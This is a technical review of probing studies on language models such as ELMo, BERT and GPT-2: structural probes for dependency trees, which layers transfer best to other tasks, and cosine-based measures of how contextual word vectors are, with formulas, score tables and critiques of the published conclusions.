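In a dependency tree, every word except the root depends on another word, its head. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The subject "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though it is right next to "was" in the sentence.

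The structural probe multiplies the difference between two word vectors by a matrix $B$ and takes the squared length of the result:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring these numbers close to the tree distances $d_T$ for all pairs of words in all training sentences:

$$\min_B\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\Bigr|$$

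A sentence of length $|s_\ell|$ has $|s_\ell|^2$ pairs of words, so dividing by $|s_\ell|^2$ keeps long sentences from dominating the loss. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence. If it does, the vectors contain a part in which distance reflects syntax.

Hewitt and Manning found by trial that squared distance worked better than ordinary distance, and Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, offered a mathematical reason. If the root is at the origin and every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem two words $m$ links apart are at distance $\sqrt m$, so their squared distance is exactly $m$. Ordinary distance can't match a tree in which some word has three neighbours, because that word would have to lie halfway between each pair of them, which is impossible for three different points.

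### A four-word example

In "Dogs that bark bite", "Dogs" is the subject of "bite", "bark" modifies "Dogs", and "that" is the subject of "bark". The matrix shows the distances between words in the parse tree, with probe predictions invented for illustration in brackets.

| | Dogs | that | bark | bite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0 | 2 (1.7) | 1 (1.2) | 1 (1.4) |
| that | 2 (1.7) | 0 | 1 (0.8) | 3 (2.6) |
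| bark | 1 (1.2) | 1 (0.8) | 0 | 2 (1.6) |
| bite | 1 (1.4) | 3 (2.6) | 2 (1.6) | 0 |

If the predicted distances were perfect, the tree's links would be all the pairs of words at distance 1. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, prove that the distances and the undirected tree determine each other. Real predictions are inexact, so Hewitt and Manning compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest and keep each link unless a path already joins its two words. In this example, the links kept are that–bark (0.8), Dogs–bark (1.2) and Dogs–bite (1.4), which form the correct tree.

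The main score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS, the percentage of true links that appear in the predicted tree. In this example it is 100%. If the probe had predicted a distance of 1.3 between "bark" and "bite", the third link would have joined those two words and the score would have been 67%. Linking each word to the next gets only that–bark right, for a score of 33%.

The spanning tree doesn't show which of two linked words is the head. To find the head, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe, with its own matrix, to make the squared length $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$ match a word's depth, which is its number of steps from the root. The depths here are 0 for "bite", 1 for "Dogs", 2 for "bark" and 3 for "that". In each linked pair, the word with the smaller depth is the head.

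The right-angled construction satisfies both probes. With "bite" at (0, 0, 0), "Dogs" at (1, 0, 0), "bark" at (1, 1, 0) and "that" at (1, 1, 1), the squared distance between "that" and "bite" is 3, and the squared length of each word's vector equals the word's depth.

### Scores for ELMo, BERT and the baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on the Wall Street Journal treebank, using a version of ELMo trained on 5.5 billion words. The correlations in the table measure how closely the predicted order of distances or depths matches the true order.

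| Vectors | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear chain (no vectors) | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of layer 0 | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained LSTM over layer 0 | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
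| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The linear chain links each word to the next and gets nearly half the links right, so a score of 50% is no evidence that the vectors encode syntax. The weighted average mixes the layer-0 vectors of the whole sentence into each word's vector, halving the weight with each word of distance, and scores only slightly higher than the chain.

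Layer 0 scores far below the chain because its vectors contain no information about position. If "the" occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences have the same vector, so the distance between them is zero and the spanning tree always links them. Layer 0 still finds the root more than half the time, presumably because the root is usually a verb and verbs can often be recognized by their form.

The untrained LSTM is the most informative baseline because it has ELMo's trained layer 0 and the same vector size. It misses 40.2% of the links, while ELMo's layer 1 misses 23.0%, so training removes 43% of the errors. By the other measure used for edge probing, the untrained LSTM achieves 33 of the 50 points that ELMo gains over layer 0. But layer 0 scores unusually low here, and most of those 33 points only raise the score to the chain's. Hewitt and Manning inspected the untrained LSTM's trees and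 found that they mostly differed from a chain in simple ways.

Like Peters and colleagues, Hewitt and Manning report a clear difference in syntax between layers. They plot the difference as curves, but their table gives numbers for only one of ELMo's contextual layers, so readers can't tell from it how much of the tree becomes harder to recover at layer 2.

They also limited the number of rows in $B$, which sets how many dimensions the probe can use. For ELMo and both versions of BERT, accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 rows, although ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions. The probe therefore needs only a small part of the vector. With 64 rows, $B$ has 65,536 trainable numbers, about an eighth as many as the two projections in the edge-probing classifier.

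### Is a linear map the right test?

The structural probe tests the strict hypothesis that a single linear map of the word vectors makes the squared distance between every two words in a sentence match their distance in the parse tree. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep neural probe would almost certainly parse better, so a low score would be evidence only against this form of encoding.

Even with the same matrix and distance formula, the score depends a good deal on the training objective. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replaced the original objective with one from an older kind of parser, the structured perceptron. This method compares the total distance along the correct tree with the total along the current minimum spanning tree, and adjusts $B$ until the two agree. On the last layer of a multilingual BERT, it raised UUAS in seven of nine languages, including by 11.1 points in English,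 but lowered the distance correlation in all nine. This makes sense because the perceptron only has to place linked words near each other and can ignore the distances between all other pairs.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, made the distance itself non-linear without adding parameters. Their most successful version uses a radial-basis function:

$$d(h_i,h_j)^2=2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

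One non-linear function improved UUAS in all six languages tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. Two others gave no consistent gain. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and note that the successful function resembles the formula for attention weights.

The formula doesn't support the first conclusion. For a given $B$, the new distance rises whenever the old one does, so it ranks all pairs of words in the same order. A minimum spanning tree depends only on that order, so a linear probe with the same $B$ would recover the same trees. The gain must therefore come from training finding a better $B$. White and colleagues explain that this could happen because their squared distance can never exceed 2, so training depends mostly on close pairs of words. Like the perceptron result, this suggests that Hewitt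 and Manning's objective understates how much of the tree a linear map can recover. Neither result shows that the map should be non-linear.

### What an undirected tree leaves out

A tree without directions or labels is a greatly simplified parse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell calculate in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) that five words can form only 125 such trees, some far more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 labels of a standard annotation scheme raises the number to over a billion.

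Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, extended the probe to identify the head and label of each link. Their polar probe still uses distance to find links, but it is also trained to make links of the same type point in the same direction and links of different types lie at right angles. It recovered 62.9% of links with the correct head and label from layer 16 of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, and 70.2% from BERT-large.

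The polar probe told the types apart no better than chance when applied to a model with random weights, so the probe doesn't learn them by itself. But that model's word vectors were random too, so it is a weak baseline.

### Nonsense sentences

People can parse Chomsky's sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" although it means nothing. A probe trained on ordinary text may learn which words tend to go together instead of learning syntax, for instance that "dogs" is a likely subject for "bark". To test this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell took sentences from a treebank of English web text and replaced many of the words with invented ones that have the right grammatical endings, which left the correct trees unchanged. They trained the probes on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa's vectors for normal sentences and tested them on the nonsense sentences.

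With the perceptron version, UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average, though BERT stayed 20.4 points above a baseline of static embeddings with position information. The only measure reported for the structural probe is the distance correlation. BERT's lead over a baseline that picks the most common tree for each sentence length shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the linear chain's 0.584.

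Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use clues from meaning, so a high score on ordinary text doesn't isolate syntax. They don't draw a conclusion about the models, and they add that the drop in scores on nonsense text may reflect a weakness of the probes, which weren't trained on such text.

The invented words may also have caused problems because these models split unfamiliar words into pieces. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first piece's vector, which may carry less information about the word's ending. ELMo processes whole words letter by letter, so it would have been a useful comparison, but they did not test it.

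In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) took sentences in five languages and replaced the content words with real words, rather than invented ones, that occur elsewhere in the same grammatical setting. They also corrected details such as "a" and "an". Native speakers rated sentences in three of the languages and judged 73% to 87% of them grammatical. A related probe, which also predicts directions and labels, scored lower on these sentences but kept most of its performance. Clues from meaning therefore seem to account for some of the score, but not most of it.

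### Which links the probe misses

Distance between words is a bigger problem. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested the structural and polar probes on BERT-large and on two larger models from 2023, Llama-2 and Mistral. It used web text and 80,000 artificial sentences that vary one property at a time. Adding adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 once the two words were three positions apart.

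When a short phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as "keys". It made more errors when the noun nearer the verb agreed with the subject in number. The failure was milder in BERT than in the two larger models, perhaps because BERT uses context on both sides of a word. Hewitt's essay had shown BERT-large trees in which the subject and verb stayed close despite several nouns between them, but it used only four sentences.

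Links deep in the tree were also harder for the probe. At a depth of ten, it did only about as well as raw distances between the model's vectors, which need no training. Word predictability made little difference, which is some evidence that the probe doesn't depend mainly on familiar word combinations. Overall, the probes still did far better than raw distances or a baseline based on word position.

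Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join adjacent words. The probe may therefore learn its bias towards nearby words from that data rather than from the language models. ELMo's edge-probing scores fell only slightly with distance, so naming a distant link is evidently much easier than finding it among all the possible pairs.

Newer models don't obviously score higher than ELMo. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports peak scores of 56% to 67% for 13 structural probes on English web text. The choice of treebank probably explains much of the gap, since *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.6% for GPT-2 on Wall Street Journal text.

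Vigneaux and colleagues scored each of 42 grammatical relations separately in BERT and four other Transformers. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries were among the easiest to recover, and links from a main verb to an adverbial clause, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", were among the hardest. In BERT, the typical distance between the linked words, the spread of those distances and the variety of the heads together explained 74% of the variation in scores between relations. At equal distances, the probe did worse on relations whose heads differ more in meaning. The trees these probes recover therefore still depend partly on vocabulary, which a fully abstract encoding of syntax would not.

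## Which layer transfers best to other tasks, and why is it rarely the top one?

The structural probes tested one kind of information in detail. Liu and colleagues instead trained linear probes for many tasks on every layer of six networks to measure transferability, which is how well a layer's frozen vectors serve tasks the encoder wasn't trained on. In ELMo, the first LSTM layer was best for almost every task. In Transformers, the best layer varied with the task and was usually near the middle or somewhat above it. The top layer, whose vectors the encoder uses to predict words, was rarely the best.

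### Six networks, layer by layer

Three of the networks are biLMs: the original two-layer ELMo, and the four-layer LSTM and six-layer Transformer that Peters and colleagues built to compare architectures. The other three are the 12-layer GPT and two versions of BERT, with 12 and 24 layers. Liu and colleagues count 17 tasks in the preprint and 16 in the published abstract. Some tasks have two datasets, so the appendix lists 21 scores for every layer.

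The chunking task splits a sentence into short phrases. Conjunct identification marks the words that "and" or "or" joins. Preposition labelling picks the sense of a preposition, such as duration for the "for" in "booked for 2 nights", and separately labels its role in the sentence. Event factuality rates whether an event took place. For example, "Jo didn't remember to leave" implies that Jo stayed, while "Jo didn't remember leaving" implies that Jo left.

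The next table shows about half the scores for the four-layer LSTM, with the best single layer in bold. The event factuality score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Scalar mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 93.4 | **97.3** | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| CCG supertag | 73.4 | **93.8** | 92.5 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 93.2 |
| Great-grandparent constituent | 42.2 | **67.7** | 63.0 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 67.5 |
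| Chunks | 70.6 | **89.8** | 87.2 | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.7 |
| Conjuncts | 15.2 | **36.4** | 31.4 | 28.6 | 26.3 | 28.4 |
| Semantic tag | 84.0 | **94.2** | 93.4 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 94.1 |
| Preposition role | 40.1 | **74.8** | 74.1 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| Event factuality | 53.6 | **73.0** | 71.0 | 70.7 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| Named entities | 64.0 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 81.6 | **82.1** | 82.4 |
| Coreference | **73.6** | 72.9 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 68.4 | 73.9 |

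Across both LSTM networks, layer 1 is the best single layer for 37 of the 42 scores. Using a higher layer often lowers the score only slightly. In the original ELMo, layer 1 averages 79.1 over nine of the tasks, and layer 2 averages 77.7. The drop is larger for tasks that depend on sentence structure, such as identifying conjuncts and predicting great-grandparent constituents.

Layer 1 also beats the scalar mix on 26 of the 42 scores and ties on one, even though the mix can put nearly all its weight on layer 1 and so should be able to match it. On conjuncts the mix scores eight points lower, but its vectors can't be missing anything that layer 1 has. The probe must have learned poor weights, or weights that fit the training sentences better than the test sentences. The result is therefore a good reason to use layer 1 in practice, but little evidence of where the information is.

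For the Transformers, the next table gives the best layer for each task, with its score in brackets.

| Task | Transformer biLM (6 layers) | GPT (12) | BERT-base (12) | BERT-large (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 1 (97.1) | 4 and 5 (93.8) | 6 (97.0) | 13 and 14 (96.7) |
| CCG supertag | 3 (92.8) | 12 (82.7) | 8 (93.7) | 16 (94.3) |
| Great-grandparent constituent | 3 (68.1) | 8 (64.0) | 8 (66.7) | 16 (67.9) |
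| Conjuncts | 4 (38.5) | 8 (33.1) | 9 (43.9) | 17 (47.8) |
| Semantic tag | 1 (93.8) | 5 (87.8) | 6 (93.7) | 13 (93.8) |
| Event factuality | 2 (70.9) | 9 (74.0) | 9 and 11 (75.1) | 19 (76.3) |
| Named entities | 5 (81.2) | 12 (58.1) | 9 (82.7) | 17 (84.4) |
| Coreference | 2 (73.0) | 5 (76.1) | 11 (76.9) | 21 (81.1) |

No task peaks below layer 6 of 12 or layer 13 of 24 in BERT, so its best layers run from the middle up, rather than usually being near the middle, as Liu and colleagues describe the best Transformer layers. In the Transformer biLM, the scalar mix beats the best single layer on 15 of the 21 scores, and it raises accuracy on great-grandparent constituents from 68.1 to 69.3. This agrees with the parsing results of Peters and colleagues, where mixing helped the Transformer much more than the LSTM.

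Across all six networks, the top layer is best for only 4 of 126 scores. Two of these are GPT's scores for supertags and named entities, where the top layer leads by less than half a point. Another is the original ELMo's score for preposition roles, where layer 2 gets 75.4% and layer 1 gets 74.1%. The printed percentages fit a test set of 456 prepositions, so the difference would be six prepositions.

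### Predicting words from every layer

Liu and colleagues attribute the top layer's poor transfer to the training objective. A biLM is trained only to predict neighbouring words, so it learns features useful for other tasks incidentally. Because each vector has a fixed size, the more of it a layer devotes to prediction, the less remains for anything else. This trade-off should be strongest in the top layer.

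Liu and colleagues tested this on the three biLMs by treating word prediction as another probing task. They froze each network and trained a new softmax on each layer to predict the next word from the forward half of the vector and the previous word from the backward half. They used 6.2 million words from the held-out part of the Billion Word corpus for training and 1.6 million for evaluation. A layer that holds more of the information needed for prediction should reach a lower perplexity.

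In both LSTMs, perplexity falls from each layer to the next, although layers 1 and 2 of the four-layer network are almost equal. In the Transformer, the top layer again has the lowest perplexity, but the layers below it show no steady trend. Liu and colleagues report that the layers that predict words better do worse on the probing tasks, and conclude that layers lose general features as they gain task-specific ones.

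For the LSTMs, the correlation between perplexity and transferability is only weak evidence of a trade-off, because both change steadily with height, and anything else that changes with height would correlate with them just as well. The Transformer's scores support the trade-off only in part. Its top layer is the worst of the six contextual layers on 11 of the 21 scores, as a trade-off would predict. But layer 1, the farthest from the output, is the worst on another seven, including conjuncts, named entities and great-grandparent constituents. Word prediction can't explain those low scores, and the network has probably not yet computed the features those tasks need. A Transformer therefore seems to build up useful features in its lower half and lose some of them near the top, while an LSTM builds most of them in its first layer.

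The argument that the top layer loses information because its vector has a fixed size is also open to doubt. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, for example, reached its best score using only a small part of ELMo's vector. If the vector has room to spare, a simpler explanation is that training doesn't reward the top layer for keeping information that doesn't improve its predictions.

### Do the upper layers encode meaning?

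Peters and colleagues explained the difference between ELMo's layers by saying that the upper one represents meaning. Liu and colleagues think it more likely that the upper layers contain some facts about meaning because those facts happen to help predict words. Both explanations fit the finding that layer 2 is better than layer 1 at telling word senses apart. The second fits because knowing whether "play" belongs to baseball or the theatre helps predict the next word.

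Comparing tasks within a single network is one way to separate the readings. If the upper layers specialise in meaning, semantic tasks should peak at higher layers than syntactic ones. In the four-layer LSTM, they mostly don't. Semantic tags, preposition roles and event factuality all peak at layer 1, as do parts of speech and supertags. Scores for preposition roles and event factuality do fall less towards the top than those for the structural tasks, and the score for named entities rises by a point. But the score for labelling semantic dependencies, such as the link between a verb and the thing acted on, falls from 93.3 at layer 1 to 89.5 at layer 4. In all four Transformers, semantic tags peak at or next to the best layer for parts of speech.

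The results conflict most sharply on coreference. In Peters and colleagues' pronoun test, the top layer of this same four-layer LSTM did best. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to distinguish a true antecedent from a random other entity, and its score fell from 72.9 at layer 1 to 68.4 at layer 4. As in edge probing, repeated names and nouns may favour the layers that best preserve word identity. The claim that meaning sits at the top of ELMo therefore depends on the choice of coreference test.

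A second approach is to change only the training objective. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three six-layer Transformers on the same text: a left-to-right language model, a BERT-style model that restores hidden words, and a translation encoder. If the objective, rather than depth alone, determines what the upper layers encode, those layers should differ across the three models.

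Networks trained on different objectives differed much more than networks trained on the same objective from different random starting weights. In the language model, information about the current word declined from layer to layer while information about the next word grew. In the BERT-style model, information about the current word first declined and then returned in the top two layers, where the model has to predict that word. The translation encoder, which doesn't predict anything directly, lost the least information about the current word.

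Voita and colleagues then split CCG supertags into the parts that concern the words to the left and to the right. For each word's vector, they checked whether its nearest neighbours shared each part. In the language model, neighbours matched on the left part more often through the lower layers and then less often, while matches on the right part increased towards the top. Both parts are syntax, so a division into syntax below and meaning above can't account for this. The right part helps to predict the next word, while the left part is mostly no longer needed in the upper layers. However, Voita and colleagues did not test word sense or coreference, so their results explain what the upper layers lose better than what semantic information they keep.

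The most direct test would use a distinction that makes no difference to the next word. An upper layer should keep that distinction if it represents meaning for its own sake, and lose it if it is devoted to prediction. There is no such experiment on ELMo, but Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn ran a close equivalent with the board game Othello in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026). They trained a Transformer to predict moves and used linear probes to read the state of each square. At every layer, the probes were better at reading squares that affect which moves are legal next than squares that don't, and the gap widened with depth.

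The irrelevant squares did not disappear, though. Rofin and colleagues traced this to two other sources of training signal. A feature that is useless for the next move can help at a later position that attends to this one. The network also applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position appears at others. An LSTM passes its state forward and reuses its weights too, so its vectors can also contain information irrelevant to the next word.

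For language, they trained tiny Transformers on children's stories and blocked the first of these two sources, so that no position could learn to prepare features for later ones. The models became clearly worse at predicting text, with a loss of 3.29 instead of 2.53, but probes for parts of speech and dependency labels did about as well as before. Simple syntax evidently arises because it helps predict the next word. This supports Liu and colleagues' account of how linguistic features get into a language model, although they had semantic features in mind, not syntax.

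### Weak probes and missing information

Linear probes on ELMo came close to the best dedicated systems on many tasks but did much worse on others. The best layer of the original ELMo scored 82.9 on named entities, against 91.4 for the best earlier system without pretraining. It scored 38.7 on conjuncts and 67.5 on great-grandparent constituents. Liu and colleagues tested whether the vectors lacked the information or the linear probe was too weak to extract it.

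Liu and colleagues replaced the linear probe with two larger ones that have nearly equal numbers of parameters. The first is an MLP with 1,024 hidden units. It still receives one word's vector at a time, so it can extract information encoded in a more complicated form but can't add any. The second puts a small LSTM, trained on the task, in front of the linear layer, so it can also gather information from the vectors of earlier words. If the two do equally well, the linear probe was too weak, but if the LSTM does much better, the word's own vector lacked information the task needs. To estimate the best achievable score, they also trained a much larger model with a two-layer bidirectional LSTM and an MLP.

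| Probe on the original ELMo | Grammatical errors | Great-grandparent constituent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29.4 | 67.5 |
| MLP | 47.5 | 78.8 |
| LSTM and linear layer | 48.9 | 85.0 |
| Two-layer bidirectional LSTM and MLP | 48.3 | 90.4 |

The linear probe is clearly too weak for detecting grammatical errors. The MLP scores 18 points higher, and adding context brings hardly any further gain. Named entities follow the same pattern, with similar scores for the MLP and the LSTM. This weakens another of the paper's conclusions, that contextual vectors hold little transferable information about entities. For entity types, at least, the vectors held much of the information, but in a form that a linear probe could not extract.

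On conjuncts and great-grandparent constituents, the task-trained LSTM did much better than the MLP, and the large model raised the conjunct score from 38.7 to 87.1. Liu and colleagues conclude that ELMo doesn't capture the information these tasks need. That is too strong for great-grandparents. The MLP, without any extra context, gains 11.3 of the 17.5 points that the LSTM gains over the linear probe, so about two-thirds of the shortfall comes from the weakness of the linear probe. The remaining information is missing from the word's own vector but may be present in its neighbours' vectors, which are available to both the LSTM and a parser built on ELMo.

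The failure on coreference was different. A linear probe on GloVe vectors scored 73.0, higher than one on either contextual layer of the original ELMo (71.3 and 68.5). Liu and colleagues did not report results for the larger probes on this task, so the cause of the failure is unknown.

### The best layer in current models

Later work on much larger models confirms that the final layer is usually a poor choice, but differs on which layer is best. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several Transformers and of the state-space model Mamba on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. Some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best was often near the middle. Like Liu and colleagues, they explain that the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective.

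*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) places the best layers higher. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, performance on several kinds of task dipped at 40% to 60% of the depth and usually peaked in the last few layers, though not consistently in the final one. A linear probe also had the most difficulty identifying the current word in that middle range, so the middle layers had made the word harder to read without yet making meaning easier to read.

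The place within a layer also matters. A Transformer layer adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward network to a running vector, the residual stream, and most studies probe that vector at the end of each layer. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, also probed seven other points inside each layer of nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. The best point was nearly always the second normalisation step in a layer 50% to 70% of the way through the model. This step rescales the vector after attention and before the feed-forward network.

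| Model | Final layer, residual stream (%) | Residual stream at 60% depth | Second normalisation at 60% depth | Best point found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Across all nine models, moving the probe to 60% depth gains about half a point if it stays on the residual stream, and 2.4 points if it also moves to the normalisation step. Normalisation only rescales a vector, so it can't add information about the text. The extra gain must come from making the same information easier for a linear probe to use. Some differences between layers may have a similar cause.

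In a small experiment, Odonnat and colleagues also probed a pretrained vision model before and after fine-tuning it on the task. Before fine-tuning, intermediate layers were best when the task's images differed greatly from the original training images. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily to the final layer, which suggests that the top layer is best when the network's training matches its use.

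That may explain some of the exceptions. In *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026), jina-embeddings-v4, a model built to produce vectors for search, does best with its final layer, by more than 2.5 points. Two Qwen3-VL models built for the same purpose peak earlier, at layer 28 of 36 and layer 20 of 28, but the smaller model's best layer beats its final layer by only 0.06 points. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, also finds that no single depth is best for all of them. In that study, Qwen3-VL does best at its final layer.

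Combining layers also helps. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) presents a method that selects a few layers for each task, which did better than both the last layer and a learned weighting like ELMo's scalar mix. In a 22-layer multilingual encoder, the method chose layer 6 and the final layer for every language tested, so the final layer can add information that a lower layer lacks, even though it is rarely the best layer alone.

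## How does the geometry of word vectors change from layer to layer?

Researchers can compare layers without linguistic labels or a trained classifier by measuring the angles between vectors with cosine similarity. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) used this method to measure how much a word's vector changes with its sentence in ELMo, BERT-base and GPT-2. In all three networks, vectors for the same word were less alike in higher layers. Part of this result comes from how cosine similarity behaves in these networks. The study's best-known figure, that a static vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, also conflicts with the formula it is based on.

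### Three measures of context

Ethayarajh took sentences from a series of sentence-similarity tasks, in which many words recur in different contexts, and kept the words with at least five. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are a word's vectors at one layer in $n$ sentences, its self-similarity is their average pairwise cosine:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w)=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(x_j,x_k)$$

A layer that ignores context gives every word a self-similarity of 1. The more the vectors depend on the sentence, the lower the score.

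Intra-sentence similarity compares the words of one sentence with each other. For a sentence whose $m$ words have the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$ with mean $\bar v$, it is

$$\mathrm{IntraSim}(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\bar v,v_i)$$

Low self-similarity with high intra-sentence similarity would mean that context simply makes the vectors of all the words in a sentence more alike. If both are low, context changes each word's vector differently.

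Maximum explainable variance, or MEV, measures how well a single direction can stand in for all of a word's vectors. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix that has singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, it is

$$\mathrm{MEV}(w)=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

Maximum explainable variance (MEV) is the largest share of the total squared length of a word's contextual vectors that lies along any one direction, the first principal component. Ethayarajh treats it as an upper limit on how well a static embedding could replace those vectors.

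Cosines are hard to interpret without knowing how similar random words are. Suppose "dog" has a self-similarity of 0.95. If the layer is isotropic, meaning that its vectors point evenly in all directions, random words have an average cosine of 0 and context has barely changed "dog". But if random words average 0.99, two occurrences of "dog" are on average less similar than two random words, so context has a large effect.

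Ethayarajh therefore subtracts a baseline from each score at each layer. For the two similarity measures, the baseline is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in different contexts, which is also the measure of anisotropy. In the example, the adjusted self-similarity is 0.95 in the isotropic layer and −0.04 in the anisotropic one. For MEV, the baseline is the share of variance across random words that one direction explains.

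### What changed with height

Of all the layers in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, only ELMo's layer 0 had an average cosine similarity of about 0 between random words. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose steeply, until the vectors of any two words in layer 12 pointed in almost the same direction. This tendency of vectors to point in similar directions, called anisotropy, was also generally stronger in the higher layers of ELMo and BERT, though in BERT it was much stronger in layer 11 than in layer 12. Ethayarajh suggests that anisotropy is inherent to putting words in context, or at least a by-product of it.

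Adjusted self-similarity was lower in higher layers of all three networks. It was 1 in ELMo's layer 0 by design, and close to 0 in GPT-2's last layer, which Ethayarajh calls almost maximally context-specific. Ethayarajh compares this to the way upper layers specialise in their training task, since a vector used to predict the next word should depend heavily on the words before it. Kunz and Kuhlmann's results support this pattern for ELMo without relying on cosines, as their probe identified the current word less often from layer 2 than from layer 1.

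The words with the lowest self-similarity across ELMo's layers were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to". These words have few dictionary senses but occur in many different contexts. If ELMo chose one stored vector for each sense of a word, its vectors for "the" would hardly vary. Ethayarajh therefore rejects the idea that these networks assign each word one of a finite number of sense vectors. That seems right, but senses can still matter. The vectors for the theatrical "play" can form a group while still differing from one another, and the word-sense test in the original ELMo paper worked because such groups exist.

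In ELMo, the vectors of words in the same sentence became more similar in higher layers. In BERT, they mostly became less similar, but remained more similar than those of random words. In most layers of GPT-2, they were no more similar than those of random words, and their similarity, adjusted for this baseline, was highest at layer 0. Ethayarajh considers BERT's and GPT-2's treatment of context more nuanced than ELMo's, since words in the same sentence needn't have similar meanings.

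### What subtracting a baseline can distort

A cosine can't exceed 1, so an adjusted self-similarity can't exceed 1 minus the baseline. If random words in GPT-2's last layer have an average cosine of 0.99, a word's adjusted score is at most 0.01, even if its vector is the same in every context. The near-zero score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2's top layer is highly context-specific. Rising anisotropy alone can lower adjusted self-similarity from one layer to the next.

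Dividing by the headroom, as Garg's formula for probe scores does, avoids this. With self-similarity $c$ and baseline $b$, the corrected score is

$$\frac{c-b}{1-b}$$

For a word with a self-similarity of 0.98 in a layer with a baseline of 0.90, subtracting the baseline gives 0.08, while this formula gives 0.80. The second number is roughly what the cosine would be after subtracting the average vector of all words from each vector.

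Intra-sentence similarity has a different problem, because the sentence mean includes the word being compared with it. For $m$ vectors of length 1 with average pairwise cosine $c$, the mean has squared length

$$\lVert\bar v\rVert^2=\frac{m+m(m-1)c}{m^2}=c+\frac{1-c}{m}$$

and the intra-sentence similarity is exactly the length of the mean, $\sqrt{c+(1-c)/m}$. Ten vectors at right angles to each other therefore score 0.32, although their average cosine is 0. Ethayarajh's baseline is the average cosine, so it doesn't remove this excess.

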